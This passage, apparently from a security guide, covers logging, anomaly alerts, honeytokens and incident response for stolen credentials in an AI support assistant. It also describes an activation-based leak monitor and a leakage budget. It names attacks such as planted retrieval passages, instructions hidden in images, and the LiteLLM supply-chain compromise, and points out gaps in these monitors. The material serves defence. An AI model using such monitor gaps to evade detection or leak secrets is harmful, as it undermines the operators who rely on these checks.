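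A provider's bill shows little more than how many tokens an account used. To reconstruct one refund made through the support assistant, the retailer needs the fields below and the time of each step.

| Field | What to store | Question with no answer if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The application or script | Which program sent the request? |
| End user | The employee's ID | Whose session was it? |
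| Credential | The key's identifier, never the key | Which key did the thief have? |
| Model | Name, version and route | Did the request go where the retailer intended? |
| Retrieved documents | Identifiers of the passages | Did a planted passage affect this answer, and which other answers used it? |
| Output | The full text | What data left? |
| Tool calls | Each call and its result | What did the application try to change? |
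| Destination | The screen, address or database row | Who received the data, and which records are now wrong? |

Each request also needs an ID number that the application includes in every log entry about it. Without one, staff can only use timestamps to match an index search to a refund, which won't work when 50 employees are using the assistant at once.

Malicious code inside the application can write false entries in the application's own log. The gateway, the index and the order database should therefore keep records that the application can't edit. None of these records will include requests from a thief who uses a copied provider key from home, because those requests go straight to the provider. The retailer can detect them by comparing the gateway's token count with the provider's bill. If the gateway recorded 100 million tokens in a month and the provider charged for 102 million,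 two million may have bypassed the gateway. Failed and repeated requests also cause small differences, so the retailer has to know how large the gap normally is.

Zhang and colleagues divide the work of such an application into eight stages and match the evidence to fourteen kinds of threat. Their suggestions for the stages that matter most here include:

- **The user's request:** the raw text, and a count of characters that don't show on screen.
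- **The search:** which passages came back and in what order, who wrote them, when they last changed, and a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code.
- **The tool's result:** besides the format check described earlier, whether text that should be data reads like an instruction.
- **The final prompt:** where the application inserted outside material, since they argue that models are more likely to follow text near the end.
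- **Intermediate outputs:** whether the application used one as input for a later step.

If the hash of the returns policy changes when the policy team hasn't edited the policy, somebody has probably tampered with it. A passage that keeps ranking first in search results across unrelated conversations may also have been planted, but a genuine returns policy might rank that way too, so a person would still have to read the passage. Zhang and colleagues are arguing for a position, and their list is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how many attacks it would catch.

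### What the providers record

A customer can't assume that its provider keeps a usable record of its prompts and answers. Amazon Bedrock can log both in full, but this logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. It has to be turned on separately in each region (a geographic group of data centres), so a thief who runs models in a region the customer never uses may leave no record of what he asked. The logging also misses calls through bedrock-mantle, one of Bedrock's endpoints.

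Bedrock automatically adds the calling role's identity to each log entry, but the support assistant always uses the same role. The employee's ID appears only if the application supplies it as a label, and a thief with the role's credentials can supply any label. The logs have to be stored in the same AWS account, so an intruder with administrator rights there may be able to delete them. The retailer should forward a copy to an account that the application's administrators can't change.

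Anthropic's Compliance API has an activity feed that records sign-ins, administrative changes and actions such as creating a file or a memory store. The customer has to enable it first. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* warns that recording isn't retroactive, so a customer that enables the feed after a theft can't recover the earlier events. The feed also records when someone switches it off. Events become available within a minute, and Anthropic keeps them for six years. For calls made with an API key, the feed can show the key's identifier, the network address and the calling program's self-reported name.

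Anthropic's Activity Feed contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic says it "does not log inference activities", so a thief who only runs models leaves no record there. The feed would be more useful against Darktrace's laboratory attack, because creating a memory store produces an event. But according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, that event currently shows the address 0.0.0.0 regardless of who caused it. An investigator would see that a new store had appeared but not whether the request came from the office. Events about files also no longer include the file's name, which nobody can look up once the file is gone.

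Anthropic gives customers much more information about their own staff. When an employee signs in to Claude Code or the Cowork agent with a company account, reviewers can retrieve the prompts, answers and tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, these transcripts omit the system instructions, show images only as placeholders, and don't cover Claude Code sessions that use an API key or run through another company's cloud. A thief who runs Claude Code on a stolen key therefore leaves no transcript. Transcripts also wouldn't show any changes an attacker made to the system instructions, or instructions hidden in a picture, like those that Park's team put in a passport image.

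A complete transcript shows what an agent did but not whether it should have had the access. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) makes this point and cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, yet 82% had found an agent in the past year that their security and IT staff didn't know about. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, finds such agents for its customers, but the figures still suggest that some organisations are too confident about their logs.

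By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain API prompts and answers for up to 30 days, to enforce its rules against misuse. Its Responses API also stores answers for 30 days unless the customer turns this off. OpenAI says its separate compliance service for ChatGPT workspaces also keeps data for 30 days, so a customer that wants a longer record has to keep downloading the data. Enkrypt AI, which sells protective filters, notes that this service doesn't cover applications that developers build on OpenAI's API, so it leaves out the retailer's support assistant.

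The retailer's best option is to keep its own record, since every legitimate prompt and answer already passes through its application and gateway. For staff who use Claude's apps, it can also have Anthropic send each prompt to the retailer's security server, which can refuse the prompt before the model runs. Anthropic's *Compliance API* calls this an inference hook. The other methods only help someone review past activity.

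### Alerts for volume and unusual behaviour

The simplest alert goes off when spending or volume passes a limit. AWS lets customers set alarms on the number of calls and tokens, and a short query on Bedrock's logs ranks callers by usage. These checks work well against LLMjacking.

A limit on total usage works badly against a thief who wants documents. Suppose the support assistant uses 100 million tokens a day, give or take 10 million. A thief who sends the example index of 10,000 passages through a model adds two million, which is within the normal daily variation. A separate limit for each key works better. If the stolen key belongs to a test script that normally uses 20,000 tokens a day, the same two million is a hundred times the usual amount. A thief who spreads the requests over many keys can still stay below every limit.

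The retailer can also compare each caller's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Useful measures include the hours, addresses and models the caller uses, the size of its prompts and the range of documents it retrieves. Whoever drained the decoy keys in the Stony Brook experiment sent prompts of about 126,000 tokens each. Prompts that long would stand out in an application whose prompts are usually 3,000 tokens.

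The employee who copies 60 records a day is harder to spot because she uses her normal computer during normal hours. It would help to compare the customer files she opened with the list of open tickets. If she opened 60 customers' files and only ten of those customers had an open ticket, she is either stealing data or doing a kind of work that the retailer should know about.

Normal usage also changes for innocent reasons, such as when a holiday sale doubles the number of tickets or a new employee asks about many different topics. If an attacker was already active when the retailer began measuring, the attacker's requests are counted as normal. Malicious code inside the application can send its requests from the expected address at the busiest time of day. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how far each query's meaning is from that of everyday queries, but a customer with an unusual problem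 also produces unusual queries.

### Searching the outputs

A pattern search checks each output for text with a known format, such as a card number or an AWS key. It takes very little compute and can run before the answer is sent. It should also cover tool calls and uploads, because a filter that checks only the text shown to the employee will miss a secret inside a web address that the assistant opens. Rewording or re-encoding the data makes a pattern search less effective. It also can't detect a secret with no fixed format, such as a plan to close a warehouse.

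A second model can review the meaning of outputs and catch some of what a pattern search misses. But it adds expense and delay to each answer, hostile text in the answer may mislead it, and it often judges each answer separately. It can also raise many false alarms. In tests by Chauhan and Revankar (2026), reported in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Llama Guard, a model built to screen other models' inputs and outputs, flagged 18% of harmless cases.

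Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose a company's applications produce a million outputs a day, of which 20 are leaks. A detector catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless outputs. The daily alerts are then

$$20 \times 0.95 = 19 \text{ true} \qquad\qquad 999{,}980 \times 0.005 \approx 5{,}000 \text{ false}$$

Of about 5,019 alerts a day, 19 are real, or one in 264. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 167 hours a day, the work of 21 people. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 53,000 harmless outputs.

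A second, slower check on the flagged outputs could remove most of the false alarms. If it kept 90% of the real leaks and 1% of the false alarms, staff would see about 17 real leaks and 50 false alarms a day. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two models that both tend to mistake long numbers for leaks would flag the same harmless invoices.

The company can also group alerts by caller. With 2,000 callers, each caller averages 2.5 false alarms per day. If all 20 leaks come from one stolen credential, that caller has about 20 alerts and is easy to find. Grouping doesn't help when 20 different people each leak one document.

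### Fake records that reveal a theft

An organisation can protect its own data with honeytokens, which are fake secrets or records like the canary credentials in the decoy experiments. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake key, so honeytokens cause far fewer false alarms than the methods above.

Suppose one customer record in every 1,000 is fake. A thief who takes $n$ records at random gets at least one fake with probability

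$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

The chance of retrieving at least one honeytoken is about 99.3% for a thief who takes 5,000 records and about 9.5% for one who takes 100. Honeytokens therefore reveal most bulk thefts but miss most small ones. They are also poor at catching targeted theft, because a thief who asks only about one famous customer will never retrieve a fake record.

Narrow permissions also make copying harder to detect with fake records. At that density, an employee who copies her 400 records has only a 33% chance of taking a fake. The retailer could instead put one fake customer in each employee's set, which for 500 employees means 500 fakes among 200,000 records. Anyone who copied a whole set would take a fake, and it would identify the employee whose set was copied.

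These calculations give the chance that the stolen data contains a fake record, not the chance that anyone notices. The index can raise an alarm whenever somebody reads a fake record, or the gateway can search outputs for fake records. If the retailer instead relies on email to the fake customer's address, it learns of the theft only if the thief writes to that customer. Dragos had the same limitation when it planted secrets in prompts.

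The retailer has to keep the fakes out of sales reports and mailing lists, and let only a few people see the list of fakes. An employee might open a fake by accident, so doing so once doesn't prove theft, but it is a reason to look at her other activity.

### Three monitors for leaked credentials

Chauhan and Revankar combined honeytokens with two less familiar methods in a prototype, published in June 2026, for agents that have credentials in their prompts. One of these monitors looks inside the model before it writes anything. It works like this:

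1. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The monitor reads the last quarter of the layers.
2. It reads them at the end of the prompt, after both the credential and the request. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the credential itself can't reflect a request that comes later.
3. For each layer, it measures how far the activations are from those of 500 harmless prompts.
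4. A small neural network turns the distances into a decision.

The distance for layer $\ell$ is

$$d_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(z_{\ell j} - \mu_{\ell j})^2}{\sigma_{\ell j}^2 + \lambda}}$$

Here $z_{\ell j}$ is the $j$-th activation, $\mu_{\ell j}$ and $\sigma_{\ell j}^2$ are its mean and variance over the harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the result stable.

On the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-2.5, this monitor ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best method that used only text. The monitor stayed accurate when an attacker asked for the credential in disguised form, because it doesn't depend on what the output looks like. However, the researchers knew where each credential was in the prompt, and they warn that results from controlled conditions don't guarantee the same performance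 in real use.

Their honeytokens are fake credentials that a program generates from the letter pairs in real ones, with random noise so that no single real credential has much influence. If a prompt contains $m$ real credentials and $k$ fakes, and the thief takes one at random, the chance of catching him is

$$\frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta)$$

where $\beta$ is the share of leaked fakes that the detector misses. With one real credential, four fakes and a 1% miss rate, this is 79%. It can drop to zero if anything in the prompt shows which credential a tool actually uses.

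The detector also needs a threshold for how closely an output must resemble a fake to trigger an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar set it with conformal calibration. They run the detector on harmless outputs and choose the threshold that lets a target share of them pass. With a target of 99%, 99.8% passed on a small set of scenarios, compared with 98.4% without calibration. The method assumes that later traffic resembles the calibration sample, but an attacker can deliberately make his traffic different.

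The third monitor deals with a secret that leaks a little at a time. It estimates how much each answer reveals, adds up the estimates over the conversation, and stops the answer when the total reaches a budget $B$. Ideally this would enforce

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t \le B$$

where $I_t$ is the information, in bits, that answer $t$ adds to what the conversation has already revealed about the secret. Chauhan and Revankar tested it with a budget of 10 on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak something. It detected 90% of them and blocked no harmless ones. Llama Guard, which judged each turn separately, detected 12%, and honeytokens alone 6%. With only 50 conversations, the true rate for the new monitor could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

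In the conversations it missed, the leaks came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the budget. The estimate is also capped at 4.09 bits per answer, while a random character from a set of 64 carries 6 bits, so an answer that reveals one whole character of a key made of such characters is undercounted. A budget of 10 bits therefore doesn't guarantee that a thief learns fewer than two characters.

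The researchers also compared combinations of methods on single prompts. The last column of the table shows how many false alarms these combinations would raise per day on a million harmless outputs.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs | 60% | 15% | 150,000 |
| Filter on outputs | 55% | 8% | 80,000 |
| Text search for honeytokens | 30% | 0% | 0 |
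| Prototype without activations | 71% | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Activations only | 88% | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 18,000 |

The full prototype adds only 16 milliseconds to a request, but at this volume about 19 real leaks would be hard to find among its 18,000 false alarms. The honeytoken false-alarm rate of zero is also uncertain because it comes from a test of 1,000 harmless prompts. A test of that size could produce no false alarms even if the true rate were as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million.

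The prototype doesn't check the contents of tool calls, where agents often use credentials, and this is its most serious gap for the retailer. Chauhan and Revankar recommend adding that check before deploying such a system. A customer that reaches a closed model through an API can't use the activation monitor, because the provider doesn't expose the activations. The leakage budget resets with each new conversation unless the application stores the total. The design also depends on an honest provider and uncompromised software, so it wouldn't help against malicious code in the retailer's application.

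### How long to keep prompts

Most of these methods work better when the retailer keeps more text, but stored text is also worth stealing, as the theft of prompt samples from Together AI showed. Anthropic's session transcripts are especially useful to thieves because Anthropic doesn't mask credentials or personal data in them and, by default, stores those from employees' own computers for six years. A thief who gets into a six-year archive could find 73 times as much as in a 30-day one.

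Zero data retention reduces this risk but also removes evidence. Under zero retention, Anthropic's compliance interface returns no transcript of a session on an employee's computer. If a thief uses a stolen key on an account with zero retention, the provider normally can't show the owner what the thief asked or received. The retailer's gateway has no record either, because the thief didn't go through it.

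Some data also remains stored under zero retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes uploaded files from zero retention, so they stay until somebody deletes them or they expire. Anthropic may also keep, for up to two years, content that its safety systems flag, and it keeps the results of its automated safety checks. OpenAI's zero-retention terms also exclude file storage. A thief with the right key could still find documents in an account whose owner believed that nothing was stored there.

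Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much data a provider needs to keep. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models. It argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers", according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

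OpenAI agrees that a provider has to look across requests but says it doesn't have to keep readable copies of them. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Automated checks read the text and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI argues that many customers handle health or financial records and have promised not to let anyone else keep them.

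Both designs need the text to exist somewhere, so the dispute is about who holds it. Each has a different weakness for a company worried about stolen credentials. A break-in at the provider could expose any text the provider can read. If the customer holds the text, an intruder in the customer's systems may be able to delete the evidence of what he did, and OpenAI wouldn't have a readable copy for comparison.

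In practice, the two companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic offers zero retention on these models to some approved organisations. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, and in some of those cases its staff may read flagged content. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read content and logs every access. With Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, customers can see that access in a signed log that Anthropic can only add entries to.

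The retailer faces the same choice about its own logs, and it doesn't have to treat all the fields alike. It could use periods like these:

| What to keep | How long | Who can read it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts, answers and tool calls | 30 days | Two security staff, with every reading logged | What data left |
| Hashes of retrieved passages | One year | The security team | Whether a known passage was in a prompt |
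| User, key identifier, time, size and destination | Two years | The security team | Who acted, when and on what scale |

Hashes can identify exact copies of a passage but not summaries, because changing one character changes the hash. Short values are also easy to recover from their hashes. A thief could hash all ten million seven-digit order numbers in seconds and find the one that matches. A keyed hash prevents this because it also requires a secret, which is stored somewhere else.

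Keeping content for only thirty days can be too short. If a stolen key sits almost idle for a month, as one did in the Stony Brook experiment, the record of whoever first tested it might already be deleted. The retailer can keep content for longer when there is an alert about a particular credential, and delete the rest on schedule. It would still lose some evidence about thefts that nobody suspects within a month, and would have to rely on the user, time and size records instead.

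## Responding to a suspected compromise

When a log entry or an odd bill suggests that a thief is using one of the retailer's credentials, the retailer has to act before it knows what he has done. This order of work stops further damage first and leaves the slower questions for later:

1. Revoke the credential, because the other steps take hours or days and the thief can keep working in the meantime.
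2. Find every credential that he could have created or read with it, and revoke those as well.
3. Preserve the logs and pause their automatic deletion, before anyone repairs or wipes a machine.
4. List what he read, which determines whose data is at risk and which other secrets need replacing.
5. List what he wrote or triggered, including stored passages, cached answers and refunds.
6. Isolate the affected data so that the assistant stops using it, then restore it.
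7. Notify the provider, the customers affected and any regulator.

Some investigators prefer to watch an intruder before revoking anything, because losing one credential warns the intruder to switch to another. Watching is risky, however, when the intruder can copy an archive in minutes. The retailer can get most of the benefit by quickly preparing the list for the second step and revoking everything on it at once.

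For that list, the retailer should check every key created since the theft, whatever the stolen one was supposed to permit. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that let an ordinary user create a key with access to administrators' functions.

Preserved logs can contain secrets too. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug that could write callers' API keys into its spending logs in readable form. Anyone who hands such logs to an outside investigator should search them for credentials first.

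Notification comes last because it relies on information from the earlier steps, but the law may require the retailer to give notice before finishing them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a personal-data breach to tell the regulator, and lets it supply the details later.

### When revoking a key would stop a service

Revoking the support application's model key also stops the assistant. Whether the retailer should set up a replacement first depends on what the key gives access to. If it gives access only to the models, a short delay adds some LLMjacking charges, which may cost less than an outage during a sale. A delay is riskier if the credential gives access to the index or the refund tool. The thief in Cloudflare's Salesforce account exported its support cases in under four minutes. The retailer should therefore revoke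 such a credential at once and have staff answer tickets by hand until it has a new one.

The retailer can make this choice easier by creating a spare key for each critical service in advance, with the same narrow permissions, and storing it where the application can't read it. If staff suspect a key has been stolen, they give the application the spare, check that one request succeeds, and revoke the old key. This might take a few minutes if they have practised. A spare doesn't help if malicious code inside the application stole the first key, because the code would steal the spare too. In that case the retailer has to move the application to a clean machine first and accept the outage.

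According to AWS, when it finds a customer's key in public, it attaches a quarantine policy that blocks certain actions but leaves the key working, so that the customer's production systems keep running. It then notifies the customer by email, on a dashboard and through a support case. The quarantine is no substitute for revocation. Datadog's *Known compromised IAM user access key* warns that an attacker can still do a wide range of dangerous things if the key's own permissions allow them.

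The retailer can improvise something similar and often stricter. If the thief is working from outside, accepting the key only from the application's own network address would block him while keeping the assistant running. Staff can then replace the key without rushing.

### The LiteLLM key that nobody revoked

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system published a version of its gateway software that stole credentials. The company's own analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the release to a mistake in May.

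On 27 May somebody committed a configuration file to one of the company's public GitHub repositories. It contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff noticed quickly and overwrote the commit, but that doesn't remove any copies other people have already made. They identified the exposed keys as needing revocation and yet never revoked the master key.

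On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to get into the platform, where he found a GitHub token. The platform needed the token only to propose changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and its access was not restricted, so the attacker now controlled every repository. GitHub usually asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but this kind of token bypasses that check.

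He then added code to the company's internal repositories that made its automated build system send him secrets. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that this happened at 22:11 UTC the same day and that he deleted the records of both runs within minutes. He obtained two engineers' tokens and got into several other internal systems, where he looked mainly for keys to model providers.

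On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from his own repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. He couldn't get the change approved, so he used the owner's token to switch off the protection. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week so that it could publish more often. Any two engineers could now trigger and approve a release, and the attacker had the tokens of two engineers.

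The malicious code ran every time Python started on an infected machine. It collected cloud credentials, saved browser passwords and the provider keys in the gateway's database, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. That is not a count of victims, and by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a related breach.

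PyPI blocked the package an hour and 44 minutes after it was uploaded. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could reach. A user who heard about the package when PyPI blocked it had less than three hours to replace their AWS keys before the testing began.

Different actions could have stopped or slowed the attack at several points:

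| Time (UTC) | What happened | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Staff removed the file and left the key valid | Revoking the key would have made the published copy useless |
| 10 October | The platform held the owner's unrestricted token | A token limited to proposing changes would probably have kept him away from the release system |
| 10 October, 22:11 | He collected more tokens and deleted the records | An alert about the deletions would have given staff ten days to respond |
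| Week of 21 October | LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule | Keeping the rule would have forced him to remove it himself, which is easier to notice |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | He overrode the protection and redirected the release system | Pausing releases automatically after such a change could have prevented publication at 11:39 |
| 21 October, 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack | Staff on call could have removed the package sooner |

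Revoking the key in May would have been by far the easiest response. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have removed the approval rule, so the rule mattered less than it might seem. They think the attacker preferred the engineers' tokens because their use was less conspicuous in the logs.

Users also lost time because of the problem in the last row. LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00, almost an hour after the researcher's report. The infected Docker images stayed available until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. The retailer should make sure somebody who can revoke its credentials is reachable at night.

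When LiteLLM suspected that its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one account it trusted. It also began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those with no sign of theft. This caution was justified because its first explanation was wrong. According to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), LiteLLM initially believed the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal deployment. A company that acted only on that theory might have replaced the token and again left the master key working.

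LiteLLM has since replaced the key it used to sign its images, and in November it stopped using a stored signing key. The November change leaves attackers one fewer secret to steal, but it wouldn't have prevented the October release, which the company's own system signed.

PyTorchKR advises users of the infected version to delete the malicious files before reinstalling the software, and to replace every secret the machine could reach. If a user replaced the secrets before deleting the files, the malicious code could collect the new ones the next time Python started.

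### Leaked keys that still work

LiteLLM had at least identified the keys it needed to revoke, which many owners of leaked keys seem never to do. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports a check of 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public code, datasets and container images since August 2022. All of them had worked when the company's scanners first found them, and 88% still worked on 10 August 2026.

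Of the working keys, 768 gave full control of a company's AWS account. These included 526 root keys, which an administrator can't restrict. The median age of the working keys was five years, among those whose age Truffle Security could see. Of that same group, 86% had no newer key alongside them, so nobody had begun to replace them.

Many owners of the keys in the 88% probably don't know that their keys leaked, so the figure doesn't measure how often organisations fail to revoke keys they know have leaked. Many of the accounts also look abandoned, since the median account that Truffle Security could check spent three cents in July. The keys aren't a random sample, because the company chose those for which it had complete credentials, out of 64,024 in total. It sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and it published the study to launch one. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access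 Keys Are Still Active* (2026) notes that the study doesn't establish that attackers used any of the keys.

The quarantined keys are better evidence that owners fail to revoke leaked keys. Of 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary AWS users rather than root users, 929 carried AWS's quarantine policy, which means AWS had detected the leak and sent its warnings. Of these, 112 had a version of the policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had ignored or missed the warning for about three years. The share of warned owners who fail to act is unknown because the count excludes those who revoked their keys.

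An incident should stay open until someone has sent a test request with the old key and seen the service reject it. This test would catch most of these failures and would have caught LiteLLM's.

### Three weeks of free credits at METR

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, lost a key in March 2026 and took weeks to notice. According to METR (2026), a researcher ran AI agents on a personal AWS server that held one of METR's model keys. The researcher had put the server on the public internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the application, much of which an AI tool had written, silently switched the login off.

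METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI. He got the agent's key by asking for it. He also added his own login key to the server so that he could return, and over three weeks he used about $600,000 worth of credits. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, and METR found no sign that the attacker took anything besides the agent's key.

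METR gives three reasons why usage averaging almost $29,000 a day, which would stand out at most organisations, went unnoticed there. Staff were used to very large experiments and to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. The internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had hit those limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone and no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

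The third reason applies to more organisations than it might seem. Startups often run on donated cloud credit, and in a large company the person who pays the bill may never meet the people who use the key. In both cases alerts have to be based on token counts, because no one will notice the spending.

When METR did respond, it roughly followed the order given above. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk, replaced the credentials on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. Making the copies first preserved evidence that wiping would have destroyed. METR also told the AI company that had supplied the credits. An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's conclusions.

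In May METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, and sent deceptive messages to staff. Before it had confirmed any theft, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A research organisation can accept an outage that large more easily than a shop can.

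The attackers failed to reach internal data, but METR was also lucky. A public tool for viewing transcripts had a bug that exposed unpublished data, and someone had accidentally put sensitive material in the same database. METR took the tool down early in its response and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher eventually reported. The attackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR has no evidence that they found the bug. METR calls both incidents near-misses.

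### Tracing what one stolen key did

Suppose the retailer discovers that a thief has copied the key its support application uses at the gateway, which also runs the application's searches and tools. The earliest suspicious request was 21 days ago. Since then, the key has been used for 40,000 calls, which wrote 1,200 entries to the retrieval index and executed 90 actions, such as refunds and changes of address. Most of this activity was legitimate work by support staff, so the retailer has to identify which calls, entries and actions came from the thief.

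If it has kept provenance records, it can start by comparing the gateway's log with the application's own. Each genuine call has a request ID in both. Say that 1,500 calls appear only at the gateway, and that they wrote 45 entries and executed four actions. (These numbers, and the ones that follow from them, are invented for the example.)

Removing those 45 entries isn't enough, because the assistant may have read them while it was helping an honest employee and then stored a summary based on them. The retailer therefore has to follow the entries forward. Let $E_0$ be the entries the thief wrote. Each further round adds the entries written by any call that had retrieved something already on the list:

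$$E_{n+1} = E_n \cup \{\,e : \text{the call that wrote } e \text{ had retrieved an entry in } E_n\,\}$$

The search ends when a round adds no new entries. Suppose the first round adds 28 entries, the second adds two and the third adds none, bringing the list to 75. Suppose also that calls retrieving one of these entries led to seven more actions, for a total of 11.

| | With provenance | Without it |
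|---|---|---|
| Calls that may be the thief's | 1,500 | 40,000 |
| Passages he may have read | At most 7,500, at five per call | Everything the key could retrieve |
| Entries to distrust | 75 | 1,200, and anything based on them |
| Actions to check | 11 | 90 |
| Time to read the entries, at 30 seconds each | 38 minutes | 10 hours |

The ten hours in the last column would matter less than the risk that a reviewer who read all 1,200 entries would still keep some of the thief's, because a well-written false passage looks like a genuine one. Without provenance, it is safer to remove all 1,200 from the index, restore a version from before the theft, and rebuild the genuine entries from the original tickets. Other applications may also have read the index during those three weeks and saved results based on it elsewhere. The retailer could not find these results, so it would have to distrust everything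 those applications wrote in that time.

Provenance also affects whom the retailer has to notify. With it, the retailer can write only to the customers who appear in a set of at most 7,500 passages, rather than having to assume that the thief read the entire index.

With provenance, the retailer can immediately hide the 75 entries and restore any genuine entries they replaced. It should clear the answer cache, which may still hold answers based on the hidden entries. It should also tell the employees who received such answers, since some may have passed false information on to customers. The retailer won't be able to undo some of the 11 actions, for example if a parcel has already gone to the wrong address.

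Checking all 90 actions would still be sensible. At 15 minutes each, that takes 22 and a half hours, and a wrongful refund or change of address that reviewers miss does direct harm. They should work from the order database and the customer's original message, not the assistant's summary.

Comparing logs fails if the thief's code ran inside the support application, because his calls would have ordinary request IDs and come from the usual address. None of the 40,000 would stand out. The retailer would have to fall back on the right-hand column of the table, even with perfect records of which call wrote each entry. It would also have to find out when the code arrived, since the theft may have begun well before the first suspicious request.
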